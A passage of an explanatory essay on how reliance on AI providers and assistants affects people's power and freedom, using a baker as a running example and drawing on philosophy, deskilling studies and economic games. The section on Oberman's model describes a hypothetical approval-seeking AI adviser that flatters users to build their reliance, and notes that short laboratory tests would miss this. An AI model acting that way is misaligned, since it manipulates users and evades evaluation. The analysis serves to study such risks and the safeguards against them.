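Joining forces would help more if enough people did it. The provider wouldn't notice if Ana left, but it might notice if every small business in the country threatened to leave at once. Emerson's example is workers organising into unions. Even loosely organised users have had some success. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model many people were attached to, from ChatGPT on the day it released GPT-5. After an outcry, it restored the model for paying subscribers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, so the protest gained those subscribers about six more months of access.

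Emerson's remaining remedy is to give the stronger party something it values, often status, which is easy to give. Ana could let the provider put her bakery in an advertisement, but the provider could easily find another bakery. It may value the feedback of its users as a group more. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a newsletter article on the AI industry, suggests that companies which keep their models closed could pull ahead by training them directly on user feedback. These companies would then need their users more, but their models would also be better than the ones Ana could switch to, so the same feedback could leave her more dependent.

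People who depend on a provider can also stop minding its demands. Emerson calls this *cost reduction*, a change in values that makes a demand less painful to meet. If Ana decides that a bakery's accounts aren't private, she will no longer resent handing them over. But she will need the assistant as much as before, and the company can make its next demand just as easily. So customers who say in a survey that they are content with a provider's terms may still not be free to refuse worse ones.

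### Where a customer could go

Providers have cut off customers much bigger than Ana. In June 2025, Anthropic ended most of its direct supply of Claude models to Windsurf, a programming tool company, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. Sumner, who ported Bun with a model made by his own employer, lost access to that model in 2026 because of US export controls.

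Switching to a rival provider may be enough when one company drops a customer, but it may not help if a government restricts all the leading providers together. Ana would then need something she already had. *Open-weight* models come closest to this. Their developers publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* explains that anyone can then download the model, run it and build on it. The developer can stop publishing new versions but can't take back a copy on somebody's own machine.

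Open-weight models have become a serious alternative to closed ones. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, Llama 2 had a combined score of about 40 when the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo had 76, but in December 2024 DeepSeek V3 came within two points of GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide for Ana, since developers can tune a model to a public test but have not tuned one to her accounts.

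Even a ten-month lag may not matter for bookkeeping, because if a closed model could do her accounts last winter, an open one can probably do them now. *My bets on open models* likewise predicts that open models will spread fastest in repetitive automation. The lag matters more in a lawsuit against her flour supplier, which will still have the better model. An open-weight model may therefore protect most of her outcome power but leave her weaker against an opponent.

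It wouldn't free her from other companies altogether. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a laptop has, so she would have to settle for a small one or rent a bigger computer. But many firms can host the same open model, and she could switch between them without having to get used to a new assistant. The company that controls a closed model decides both whether to keep offering it and who may host it.

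The effort of switching providers is harder to measure than the differences between models. Ana would have to move her saved instructions, her records of past orders, and the links to her bank and suppliers. She would probably keep her skill at giving instructions, which mattered more than the choice of model in the used-car experiment.

### What people can still do by themselves

Ana could also fall back on her own skill, unless she has let it lapse. Her skill affects her dependence on AI as a whole more than her dependence on her current provider, because while rival providers exist, she would rather switch to one of them than do the work by hand again.

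The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting growths. From then on, the system was on or off depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations (226 of 795) and 22.4% of the later ones (145 of 648).

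The comparison that found a fall of six percentage points in three months wasn't randomised, and the two sets of patients differed in age and sex. The researchers adjusted for this and still found a decline. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study, Zhou (2025) says other differences probably remained. She also notes that the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find.

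A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
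|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small change.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the loss may fade once people get used to working without help. For Ana, the Polish study resembles an outage she expects to end, while the Norwegian trial resembles losing the assistant permanently. She might do worse in the outage because she would be out of practice and have no time to recover. The evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*,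 a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of doctors losing skill only in the Polish study.

There is better evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill to begin with. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. According to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*, the AI group averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because people without the assistant had run into more errors and fixed them on their own.

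The assistant also did not save a significant amount of time on average, although everyone who had it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without it did not. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found that how people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four people who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood took 24 minutes and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the higher scorers may have learned more because they were more curious, rather than because of how they used the assistant.

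The trial also gave some accidental evidence of how much people want AI. In an early pilot, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings only lowered this to about 25%. They were paid crowd workers who wanted to finish, so this may reflect convenience more than need. Both researchers have ties to Anthropic, which sells AI assistants and had a commercial reason to hope for a different result.

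The quiz came right after the tasks, so it couldn't show what people would remember later. In a 2023 experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, beginners who had learned with an AI code generator did about as well without it a week later as those who had learned unaided. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those who had made the rosters of elite contests. This was a correlation, and the elite users may have practised differently in ways unrelated to AI.

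These studies suggest that Ana is in less danger than a baker who opens a first shop next year. Ana did her own books for years and could probably relearn what she has forgotten, while the newcomer may never learn bookkeeping. A provider couldn't see this difference in its records. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that it is much easier to see in usage data that people are applying skills they already have than whether they are forming new ones.

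### Dependence that people already accept

Ana depends on her electricity company more than on her AI provider, because her ovens don't work without power. She doesn't usually think of this as a threat to her freedom. In many countries, regulators limit what an electricity company can charge, require it to serve anyone who pays, and make it give notice before cutting anyone off. Similar rules apply to the banks that hold her money.

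Emerson's account of authority helps explain why this works. A dean can force a professor to hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean ordered the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty would take the professor's side. Regulation gives Ana similar allies without her needing to organise them. She still depends on the electricity company, but the company can use her dependence only for purposes that the rules allow. So a person can be highly dependent without being dominated, as long as the power over her is legitimate.

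AI providers face fewer rules of this sort, but they do have to compete for customers. In the earlier example, if the rival were as good as Ana's assistant and switching were free, the provider couldn't charge her a dollar more. A company that can't tell which customers would leave has to treat all of them about as well as it treats those who might.

That protection is weaker for a customer the provider has a reason to single out. Windsurf lost its supply because it looked likely to become part of a rival, OpenAI. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, which is an ordinary business reason but did not help Windsurf's users. Sellers on online platforms and farmers with software-locked tractors have also depended on companies whose interests differed from theirs.

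Electricity is an imperfect model for regulating AI. It is the same whoever supplies it, but AI models vary in quality, so a duty to keep serving Ana would mean little if the provider could meet it with a model that did her accounts badly. Unlike electricity, an assistant can also advise Ana on what to bake, and people can come to rely on its advice as well as its labour.

A required notice period would be easier to enforce. With three months' warning, Ana could move her records, try another assistant, and practise doing the accounts by hand. She would have the same alternatives if she got only five days' warning, but not enough time to use most of them.

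## Getting what one wants and deciding for oneself when choices are delegated to AI

Even with good rivals to switch to and a long notice period, Ana might hand more and more of her choices to the assistant. Suppose she used to choose each week between stoneground flour from a nearby mill and cheaper flour from a large supplier. Now the assistant picks, and it nearly always orders what she would have. She gets what she wants with less effort, but she no longer makes the choice. Philosophers disagree about whether she is still as free as before.

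### Effective freedom and freedom as control

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguished *effective freedom*, a person's power to get what they would choose, regardless of who exercises control, from *freedom as control*, which is making the choice oneself. He developed the distinction in *Liberty as Control* (1982), the lectures *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (1985) and the book *Inequality Reexamined* (1992). Sen valued active choice, but thought it was only one part of living freely. In the 1992 book, he says it is often very hard to give each person "all the levers of control over her own life" (quoted in Begon's *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, 2015).

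*Capability and Freedom* (Pettit 2001) recounts two of Sen's examples. In one, doctors withhold a treatment from an unconscious patient because she would have refused it, even though they think it would improve her chances. She makes no choice while she is unconscious, but her preference determines how she is treated. In the other, police prevent muggings. A pedestrian who doesn't want to be mugged gets what she wants, although the police exercise all the control.

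Effective freedom is close to power-to, and closer still to Morriss's ableness, because it depends on a person's actual circumstances. Sen noticed the overlap in his lecture *Freedom of Choice* (1987), which cites the economist Frank Knight. Knight thought that people too poor to buy something lacked power, and that saying they lacked freedom was a misuse of words. Sen didn't much mind whether people called it power or freedom, as long as they gave it its proper importance.

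In the same lecture he criticised the way economists value choice. In standard theory, a set of options is only as good as the best one in it. By that measure, a baker who was going to buy stoneground flour anyway would lose nothing if every other flour disappeared from the market. Sen thought this confused how much freedom she has with how much that freedom adds to her well-being. If Ana's assistant stops showing her the flours she never buys, her bread will be just as good, but she will have fewer options to choose from.

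### Benefits that arrive without anyone choosing them

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen reviewed Sen's 1992 book in *Amartya Sen's Unequal World* (1994). According to Begon, he objected that many good things reach people who do nothing to get them. Milk nourishes a baby, a drip nourishes a hospital patient, and people stay healthier where there is no malaria. Cohen agreed that these benefits matter but denied that they are instances of freedom, which he took to require real control over one's life. Olsaretti (2005) states the objection as a dilemma in which Sen either stretches the word "freedom" too far or holds an "athletic" view of well-being, on which people benefit only from what they actively achieve.

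Cohen could say that Ana's flour is a benefit to her but not a matter of freedom. That seems right if the flour suits her only by luck, but less right if the assistant orders stoneground because she wants it. Cohen distinguished two things people value when they exercise freedom. One is that the world conforms to their will, and the other is that they make it conform themselves. He thought the second sometimes matters very little. Ana may feel that way about flour, though probably not about whether to open a second shop.

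Sen replied that he had never intended anything athletic. Begon defends him differently. She accepts that freedom requires control and argues that governments should aim to provide it, whatever else makes a life go well. She uses "freedom as control" more broadly than Sen, because she thinks a person's preference can be in control even when someone else carries it out. When a policy affects everyone in an area, as eradicating malaria does, no single person can control it, so she wants the affected group to decide. On her view, the residents of Ana's town should have had a collective say in whether software would write their planning rules.

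Begon and Sen also disagree about a disabled woman who needs help to leave her house. Sen thought she had the same capability whether volunteers always helped her or servants had to obey her. Begon thinks the volunteers' goodwill might run out, and that the woman might have to work to keep it. Begon adds that machines could replace the servants. Ana's assistant looks like one of those machines, but the AI provider can change which instructions it follows, so in this respect Ana may be more like the woman who relies on volunteers.

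### Whether the outcome follows the preference

Pettit also defends Sen, by stating more exactly what effective freedom requires. A person's preference must be *decisive*, meaning that she gets the outcome because she prefers it, even if she doesn't make the choice herself. Abizadeh's welcome test is a similar test for power. Pettit adds that the person's preference must be decisive whatever it is, and whatever other people favour.

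He supports the first condition with the case of a prisoner. If getting what one prefers were enough for freedom, a prisoner could make himself free by learning to like prison. Freedom also requires that the prisoner would get out if he preferred to.

By this standard, an assistant that satisfies Ana more often may leave her less free. Suppose she wants stoneground flour in nine weeks out of ten, and the cheaper flour in the tenth, when she bakes rolls for a school. One assistant orders stoneground every week, so it matches her wishes 90% of the time. Another reads her baking plan and gets her preference wrong 15% of the time, so it matches them 85% of the time. Dahl's subtraction can measure how much difference her preference makes:

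P(stoneground, if she wants it) − P(stoneground, if she doesn't)

The difference is 1 − 1 = 0 for the assistant that always orders stoneground and 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 for the one that reads Ana's plan. If Ana went only by how often she was satisfied, she would keep the assistant that ignores her plan.

The second condition is that getting what one prefers must not depend on other people's favour. Pettit imagines an oil-rich ruler who spends his income on his poor subjects because he feels like it. He feeds them, hires excellent teachers and flies the sick to the best hospitals abroad. They may decline any of it, so the outcome follows their preferences, but only while the ruler is in the mood. Pettit thinks they lack freedom for that reason. In a second version, they secure their benefits by flattering the ruler and his favourites. If dependence on favour didn't matter, they could become free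 by learning to enjoy flattering people, just as the prisoner could by learning to enjoy prison. Sen never stated this condition, but Pettit argues that Sen's reasoning supports it.

An assistant could follow Ana's every wish and still fail here if its provider could at any time redirect her orders to a supplier that pays the provider a commission. Pettit grants that dependence on favour comes in degrees. If competitors and regulators make it hard for the provider to do this, Ana is in a much better position than the ruler's subjects.

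Neither condition requires Ana to check every order. Pettit describes *virtual control*, in which a person lets an arrangement run while it suits her and revises it when it doesn't. His chapter *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* treats this as separate from whether she makes the choice herself. Ana has virtual control over the kind of flour she gets, because she would feel the difference in the dough. She has much less control over the price, because she might not notice a bad one. In Anthropic's market experiment, employees with the weaker agent got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair. Others could watch prices for Ana, since Pettit allows activists and consumer groups to act for people who accept their help. A bakers' association that compared its members' flour bills would give her some control she couldn't have alone.

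### Control over large goals and small ones

A definition of control from outside this debate also leaves room for delegation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the result isn't a foregone conclusion. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, even though it happens every day as people would wish. The paper also aims to shift attention away from control over things. A farmer who controls his fields well and has a great harvest will still go hungry if he can't cook.

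By this definition, Ana can be in control without ordering any flour herself. Chin and colleagues distinguish whoever sets the goals from the system that achieves them, and Ana's system can include an assistant. The system has to work as a loop, sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, acting, and then sensing what has changed. It also needs enough capacity to cope with problems, such as a mill running out of flour before a holiday.

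Goals have levels, with ideals at the top, followed by strategic, tactical and operational goals. Ana's ideal might be to feed her neighbourhood well. Her strategic goal is to be known for sourdough, her tactical goal is to buy from a good mill, and her operational goal is to place this week's order. Chin and colleagues point out that someone can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. For example, a delivery company doesn't steer its lorries, but it can still get the parcels delivered by setting routes and bonuses for its drivers.

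This is probably the best answer to the worry that delegating anything makes a person less free. Ana can make the large choices herself and be content with effective freedom over the small ones. But small choices can together settle a large one. If the assistant buys the cheaper flour for a year, the nearby mill may close, and then Ana can't have the sourdough bakery she wanted. Chin and colleagues therefore require that the lower goals stay in line with the higher ones and that the person can reset both. They also warn that AI can lead people to replace their goals with less productive ones. If Ana asks the assistant what kind of bakery to run and adopts whatever it suggests, she keeps very little control at any level.

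Chin and colleagues' definition is more lenient than Pettit's about depending on someone else's favour. The oil ruler's subjects can set and achieve goals as long as he stays generous. Under the definition, they would count as in control if his generosity were reliable enough, and how reliable it must be depends on the context.

### Advice that a person stops checking

Ana could also ask only for advice and formally make every choice herself. Researchers once hoped that an AI system that could only answer questions would be safe, because people could always ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that being free to ignore one answer doesn't guarantee much over a long relationship. His example is a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right. A year later, he follows the route turn by turn and couldn't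 work it out alone.

In Oberman's model, *e* is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. The rest of the time, she does what she would have done anyway. After each round of advice, the fraction changes as follows:

e′ = (1 − d)e + h(1 − e)

Here *h* is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance, and *d* is how quickly reliance fades. The factor (1 − e) slows growth as less independent behaviour remains.

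Suppose Ana can bake either sourdough, which she values, or a quick loaf, which is easier. Alone, she would bake sourdough every day. Instead, she asks the assistant each morning, starting with no reliance on it. If h is 0.1 and d is 0.02, e is 0.1 after one round and 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.188 after two.

| Rounds of advice | Fraction that follows advice (e) | Sourdough she can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
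| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.39 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 20 | 0.77 | 23% |
| Eventually | 0.83 | 17% |

Reliance, e, levels off at h/(h + d), or 0.83, where it grows and fades by equal amounts. It fades much more slowly than it grows. If the assistant stopped building reliance after ten rounds, e would still be 0.49 ten rounds later.

The last column shows what Ana could secure if the advice were as bad as possible, with the assistant always recommending the quick loaf. She would then bake sourdough only on the days she followed her own plan, a fraction 1 − e. This guarantee can't improve as e rises, because an adviser with more influence can always imitate one with less. At e = 0.6, the assistant could give harmful advice two thirds of the time and otherwise recommend whatever Ana already planned to do, which has the same effect as always giving harmful advice at e =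 0.4. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything she might have done anyway, which is realistic for a system that can write almost any text.

A kind assistant would recommend sourdough every day, and Ana would bake it. Her guarantee after ten rounds would still be only 40%, because she would follow the advice just as often if it turned bad. Oberman, who connects his measure with Pettit's work on domination, counts this as lost power even though nothing bad has happened. Ana is then in the same position as the oil ruler's subjects, except that she is in it because of her own habit of following the assistant's advice.

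### When an adviser gains by building reliance

The assistant can do this without wanting power. Oberman imagines an adviser that only tries to earn its user's approval. In each round, it can give the most helpful answer or a more flattering, slightly less useful one. Only the flattering answer builds reliance. That answer earns less approval now, but Oberman assumes that people who rely on an adviser second-guess it less and rate the same answer higher, so the adviser earns more approval later.

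Whether this pays depends on the adviser's patience *g*, the weight it gives to the next round's approval compared with this round's. Suppose one flattering answer costs 0.1 of approval and raises reliance from 0 to 0.01. Suppose also that reliance doesn't fade, and that 0.01 of reliance adds 0.01 of approval to every later round. The later gain is then worth

0.01 × g/(1 − g)

At g = 0.9 this comes to 0.09, which is less than the approval that flattery would lose now, so the adviser just answers. At g = 0.95 it comes to 0.19, which is more than that loss, so the adviser gains by flattering. The gain and the loss are equal when g is about 0.909. More generally, an adviser starting from zero reliance gains by flattering when g is above c/(ah + c(1 − d)), where *c* is the approval it gives up now and *a* is the approval that complete reliance would add.

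If reliance doesn't fade, the adviser builds it up early and then stops, because each further message has less independent behaviour left to replace. In this example, the adviser stops when reliance reaches about 0.47 if g is 0.95, and about 0.90 if g is 0.99.

The length of the relationship matters in the same way. Suppose g is 0.95 and Ana's reliance returns to zero after every session. In a session of 15 rounds, a flattering first answer gains 0.097 in later approval, slightly less than the approval it loses at first. In a session of 16 rounds it gains 0.102, which is more than it loses, so the adviser flatters her. One more round changes the adviser's behavior even though its aim is the same, so a laboratory that tested it only in short conversations would miss the flattery.

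### Safeguards on advice

Oberman compares three safeguards. The weakest is a check at launch, when Ana still ignores the assistant. An inspector confirms that no message can shift her behaviour by more than the assistant's current influence. Every later message passes the same check, because the limit rises with the influence.

A cap on influence works better if the conversation can't change it. Ana might decide in advance to plan every third day without asking the assistant. Her reliance could then never exceed two thirds, and she could guarantee sourdough on at least a third of days. The assistant would still gain by building reliance up to the cap.

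The third safeguard is a regular reset, which returns reliance to its starting level. If resets come often enough, the adviser has no reason to build reliance, because it would lose that reliance before gaining enough from it to make building it worthwhile. This result assumes that each session starts from zero, which seems doubtful for Ana. The provider can delete what the assistant remembers about her, but not her habit of trusting it. Oberman acknowledges that an adviser's influence within a session can be large when the user already trusts it at the start. A reset probably works better for people who use a chatbot only occasionally than for Ana.

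Neither a cap nor a reset reverses what has already happened. If Ana signed a ten-year lease because the assistant recommended it, she would still owe the rent after she stopped following its advice. A cap also limits good advice along with bad, and a reset erases useful knowledge of her business.

### A person who learns from advice

Oberman's theorems concern an imagined adviser, and he doesn't measure how fast real people come to rely on one. His model also allows only two responses to advice: following it or doing what one would have done anyway. A driver who hears an unexpected turn recommended might instead infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Ana might likewise infer from a recommendation to bake quick loaves that rain will keep customers away, and bake half as much sourdough. Oberman acknowledges that his model leaves out this response. A person who can use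 advice this way can guarantee at least as much as one who can't, but he hasn't settled whether her guarantee also falls steadily as she relies more on the adviser.

This omission seems the most important, because good advice is meant to help people make their own plans. Ana could ask the assistant about everything and still decide for herself, as a minister can with a good civil servant. To tell whether she is deciding for herself, someone would have to look at whether she ever does anything the assistant did not recommend, rather than at how many questions she asks.

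The model also leaves out how bad results would make Ana warier, because only the adviser's messages change how much she relies on it. In real life, a week of unsold bread would make her doubt the advice. That doubt should protect her more against obvious mistakes than against slightly high prices.

Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It treats what Ana wants as fixed, although the assistant might gradually persuade her that sourdough isn't worth the trouble. It also assumes that she bakes and plans as well as ever on the days she decides alone. If her skill declined, she would lose value even if she relied on the assistant no more than before, and neither a cap nor a reset would necessarily restore what she lost.

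### Conditions for delegating freely

The accounts differ over which conditions an arrangement like Ana's has to meet. The table applies them to her flour orders.

| Account | Follows a change of mind | She can revoke it | She understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective freedom (Sen) | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Freedom as control, in Sen's sense | Not enough | Required for her choice to delegate | Required for her choice to delegate |
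| Decisive preference (Pettit) | Required | Required, without anyone's favour | Someone must be able to notice failures |
| Begon's freedom as control | Required | Required, without anyone's permission | Required when she decides to delegate |
| Setting and achieving goals (Chin and colleagues) | Required for the goals she keeps | Required if the method stops working | Results, but not inner workings |

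Sen's example of an unconscious patient illustrates the first row. She can't revoke anything or understand what the doctors are doing, but they still act on what she would have wanted. On the strict view that freedom means making the choice oneself, Ana has given up the choice of flour, however well the assistant follows her wishes. She still chooses whether to delegate, if she can take the ordering back and knows what she handed over. Begon requires a similar understanding, because she thinks people choose freely only if they know the relevant facts, reason carefully and are not coerced.

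Oberman's model mainly affects the column on revoking. Ana may have the right to cancel at any time, but at a reliance of 0.83 she acts on her own plan only one day in six. That right protects her only if she would still use it when the advice got worse.

She can test some of this easily. She can tell the assistant one week that she wants the cheaper flour and see whether the order changes. She can also do the ordering herself for a fortnight to find out whether she still can. But these tests won't show whether the provider is able to redirect her orders for its own benefit, because an assistant that follows her today would look the same whether or not the provider had that power. For that she needs published terms and somebody with the authority to enforce them.

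## How individual gains can cause a shared loss of control

Ana can ask her AI provider for better terms, but she can't control how everybody else in town uses AI. Suppose again that the bank receives so many AI-written loan applications that it replaces its loan officers with software. Each application was worth sending, and no applicant meant to get rid of the loan officers, but together the applications had that effect.

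Kulveit and colleagues make a more general version of this argument. People and firms adopt AI because it helps them. Human work and judgment then become slow and expensive by comparison, so organisations use less of them. Institutions that need people less also have less reason to answer to them. Those who don't adopt AI fall behind those who do, so few hold back for long. Even before AI can do a job, a firm that expects it to do so soon has less reason to train people for that job.

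There is good evidence that people adopt AI because it helps them, and some evidence that those who don't fall behind and that organisations use fewer people. The claim that institutions will stop being accountable to people is mostly a prediction.

### A game with 100 business owners

A simple game shows how people can all end up worse off when each of them does what pays. Suppose 100 business owners each decide whether to adopt AI. Adopting earns an owner 3, in whatever unit she would use to weigh a free afternoon against a say in decisions. It also costs the group 5, because it pushes the bank and the council a little further towards dealing with software instead of people. All 100 owners share that cost equally, so each adoption costs every owner 0.05. If *k* owners adopt, the results are:

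Each adopter: 3 − 0.05*k*

Each abstainer: −0.05*k*

| Owners who adopt | Each adopter gets | Each abstainer gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.95 | −0.05 |
| 60 | 0 | −3 |
| 99 | −1.95 | −4.95 |
| 100 | −2 | – |

Each owner is 2.95 better off if she adopts, whatever the others do. So all 100 adopt, and each ends at 3 − 5 = −2, although they would all have stayed at 0 if nobody had adopted. When only one owner has not adopted, she is the worst off, at −4.95. Until 60 owners have adopted, every adopter is better off than she was at the start, so an early survey of adopters would not reveal the problem.

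If each adoption costs the group 2 instead of 5, each owner still gains by adopting, whatever the others do. All 100 still adopt, but each ends up better off, at 3 − 2 = 1. In general, adoption spreads if the adopter's gain is larger than her own share of the cost, but it leaves everyone worse off only if that gain is smaller than the whole cost. The argument therefore depends on the size of the shared cost, which the speed of AI adoption does not measure.

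The steady cost is a simplification. A real bank would probably keep its loan officers until applications passed some number and then replace them all at once. Most businesses could then truthfully say that their own applications had made no difference.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyses a game of this kind in which firms replace workers with AI. A firm keeps everything it saves on wages, but its former workers have less to spend, and all the firms share the lost sales. If every task is equally easy to automate and there are enough competing firms, they all automate everything. This leaves them worse off if each automated task costs the industry more in sales than it saves in wages.

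Firms can also automate too much when the saving is larger than the lost sales, provided that some tasks are harder to automate than others. In one illustration, AI does a task for 30% of the wage, saving 70%, while each automated task reduces the industry's sales by 35% of the wage. Firms in a very competitive market then automate twice as much as is best for them jointly. According to the model's profit formula, they earn no more than if none of them had automated.

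But if displaced workers find better-paid jobs, their spending rises and firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely, because displaced workers have usually suffered lasting losses of income. The shared cost in their model is lost sales, and they don't estimate what people lose by having less say in decisions.

### Parents who buy what they would ban

People sometimes adopt AI because others have, even if they would prefer that nobody did. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which parents of teenagers said how much they would pay for a three-month subscription to a leading AI model for their child's education if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. Their answers determined whether they received the subscription or money. The average amount rose by about $11, or more than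 60%, when the share of other teenagers using AI rose from 20% to 80%.

Yet 44% of parents would have preferred that no student used AI. That share was 57% among parents who had also read about a trial in which students given AI later did worse without it, but reading about the trial barely changed what parents would pay.

To test whether parents took AI's popularity as a sign that it was good, the researchers told some parents that 80% of teenagers in their state used AI and others that 40% did. The higher figure didn't significantly improve parents' opinion of AI. When parents who wanted a ban explained why they still let their child use AI, the most common reason, given by about a fifth, was that children who didn't use it would fall behind.

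These experiments show that parents fear teenagers who abstain will fall behind, but they don't show that those teenagers actually do. On the job website described earlier, applicants who kept writing their own letters lost some of their influence on employers once others had AI, which is better evidence that people who abstain fall behind.

The parents' situation may also be easier to fix than that of the 100 business owners. In a later experiment, most parents said they would not let their child use AI if other children didn't. An owner in the game, by contrast, would adopt even if no one else did. Parents like these might keep an agreement to abstain without enforcement, if they trusted the others to do the same.

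### Scientists who publish more on fewer topics

The largest study of individual gains and shared losses is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026. It examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to use titles and abstracts to identify papers that had used AI, and checked its classifications against those of human experts. The model identified 310,957 such papers, 0.75% of the total.

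Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who didn't. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders after an expected 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 for those who didn't.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers used another language model to represent each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects are close together. They took samples of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. These papers were also spread less evenly across topics. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that more people were working on the same problem without building on each other's work.

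The likely reason for this narrowing is that AI works best in subjects that already have a lot of data, so scientists who want its benefits have a reason to choose those subjects. Science can become narrower this way even if no scientist wants it to.

Hao and colleagues say that they can't fully establish that AI caused these differences. Ambitious scientists at rich laboratories may be more likely both to use AI and to publish a lot. However, AI users still had an advantage when the researchers compared people with similar early careers. Their method also misses AI use that a paper's title and abstract don't mention. Most of the data predate chatbots, so the results for recent AI are preliminary.

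The study compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't. If scientists write the AI papers in addition to the papers they would have written anyway, science as a whole may cover as many topics as before. The citation advantage also couldn't extend to everyone. If every scientist adopted AI, they might all publish three times as much, but readers would not have five times as much attention to give them. The gain from adopting would shrink as others adopted, which makes a collective loss more likely than in the game, where the gain is always 3.

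Nobody knows whether the shared loss is larger than the gain in this case, because there is no agreed way to weigh a 4.63% narrower range of topics against three times as many papers. Narrowing also isn't inevitable. *Incentives shape how humans co-create with generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which people could use AI for creative writing. Those rewarded for being more original than their peers produced a more diverse set of texts than those rewarded only for quality. Research funders could similarly pay more for work on neglected subjects, which would give scientists back some control over where their field goes.

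### More lawsuits for the same judges

Courts may be seeing something like the flood of applications at Ana's bank. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those involving prisoners. People representing themselves accounted for about 11% of cases for years, but 16.8% in 2025. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports that people representing themselves filed about 23,000 new suits a year between 2005 and 2022, and 41,490 in 2025.

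Most of the growth was where AI should help most, in cases that depend on formulaic documents, such as consumer credit disputes. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the study can't prove that AI caused the increase. *The New Pro Se*, a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, found a similar rise that remained after adjusting for earlier trends. This makes coincidence less likely, but another change at about the same time could still be responsible.

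According to 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, the cases also contain more motions, and a judge has to deal with each one. Shah and Levy note in *Pro Se Automation* that federal courts can't simply refuse cases and that few new judges are on the way. If the judges fall behind, everyone with a case will wait longer, including people who never used AI.

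The individual gain may be small too. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes research that found AI made little difference to results, and other data suggesting that judges dismiss AI-drafted suits earlier and more often. In Morriss's terms, AI may have enabled people to file a lawsuit without enabling them to effect the result they want.

Still, lawsuits let ordinary people hold a bank or landlord accountable, so the increase in lawsuits could give them more control. The predicted loss of control would come later, if overloaded courts let software decide the simpler cases. Courts could instead raise the filing fee or hire more staff. A higher fee would keep judges in charge but shut out some of the people AI had just helped to bring a case.

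### Whether institutions will stop needing people

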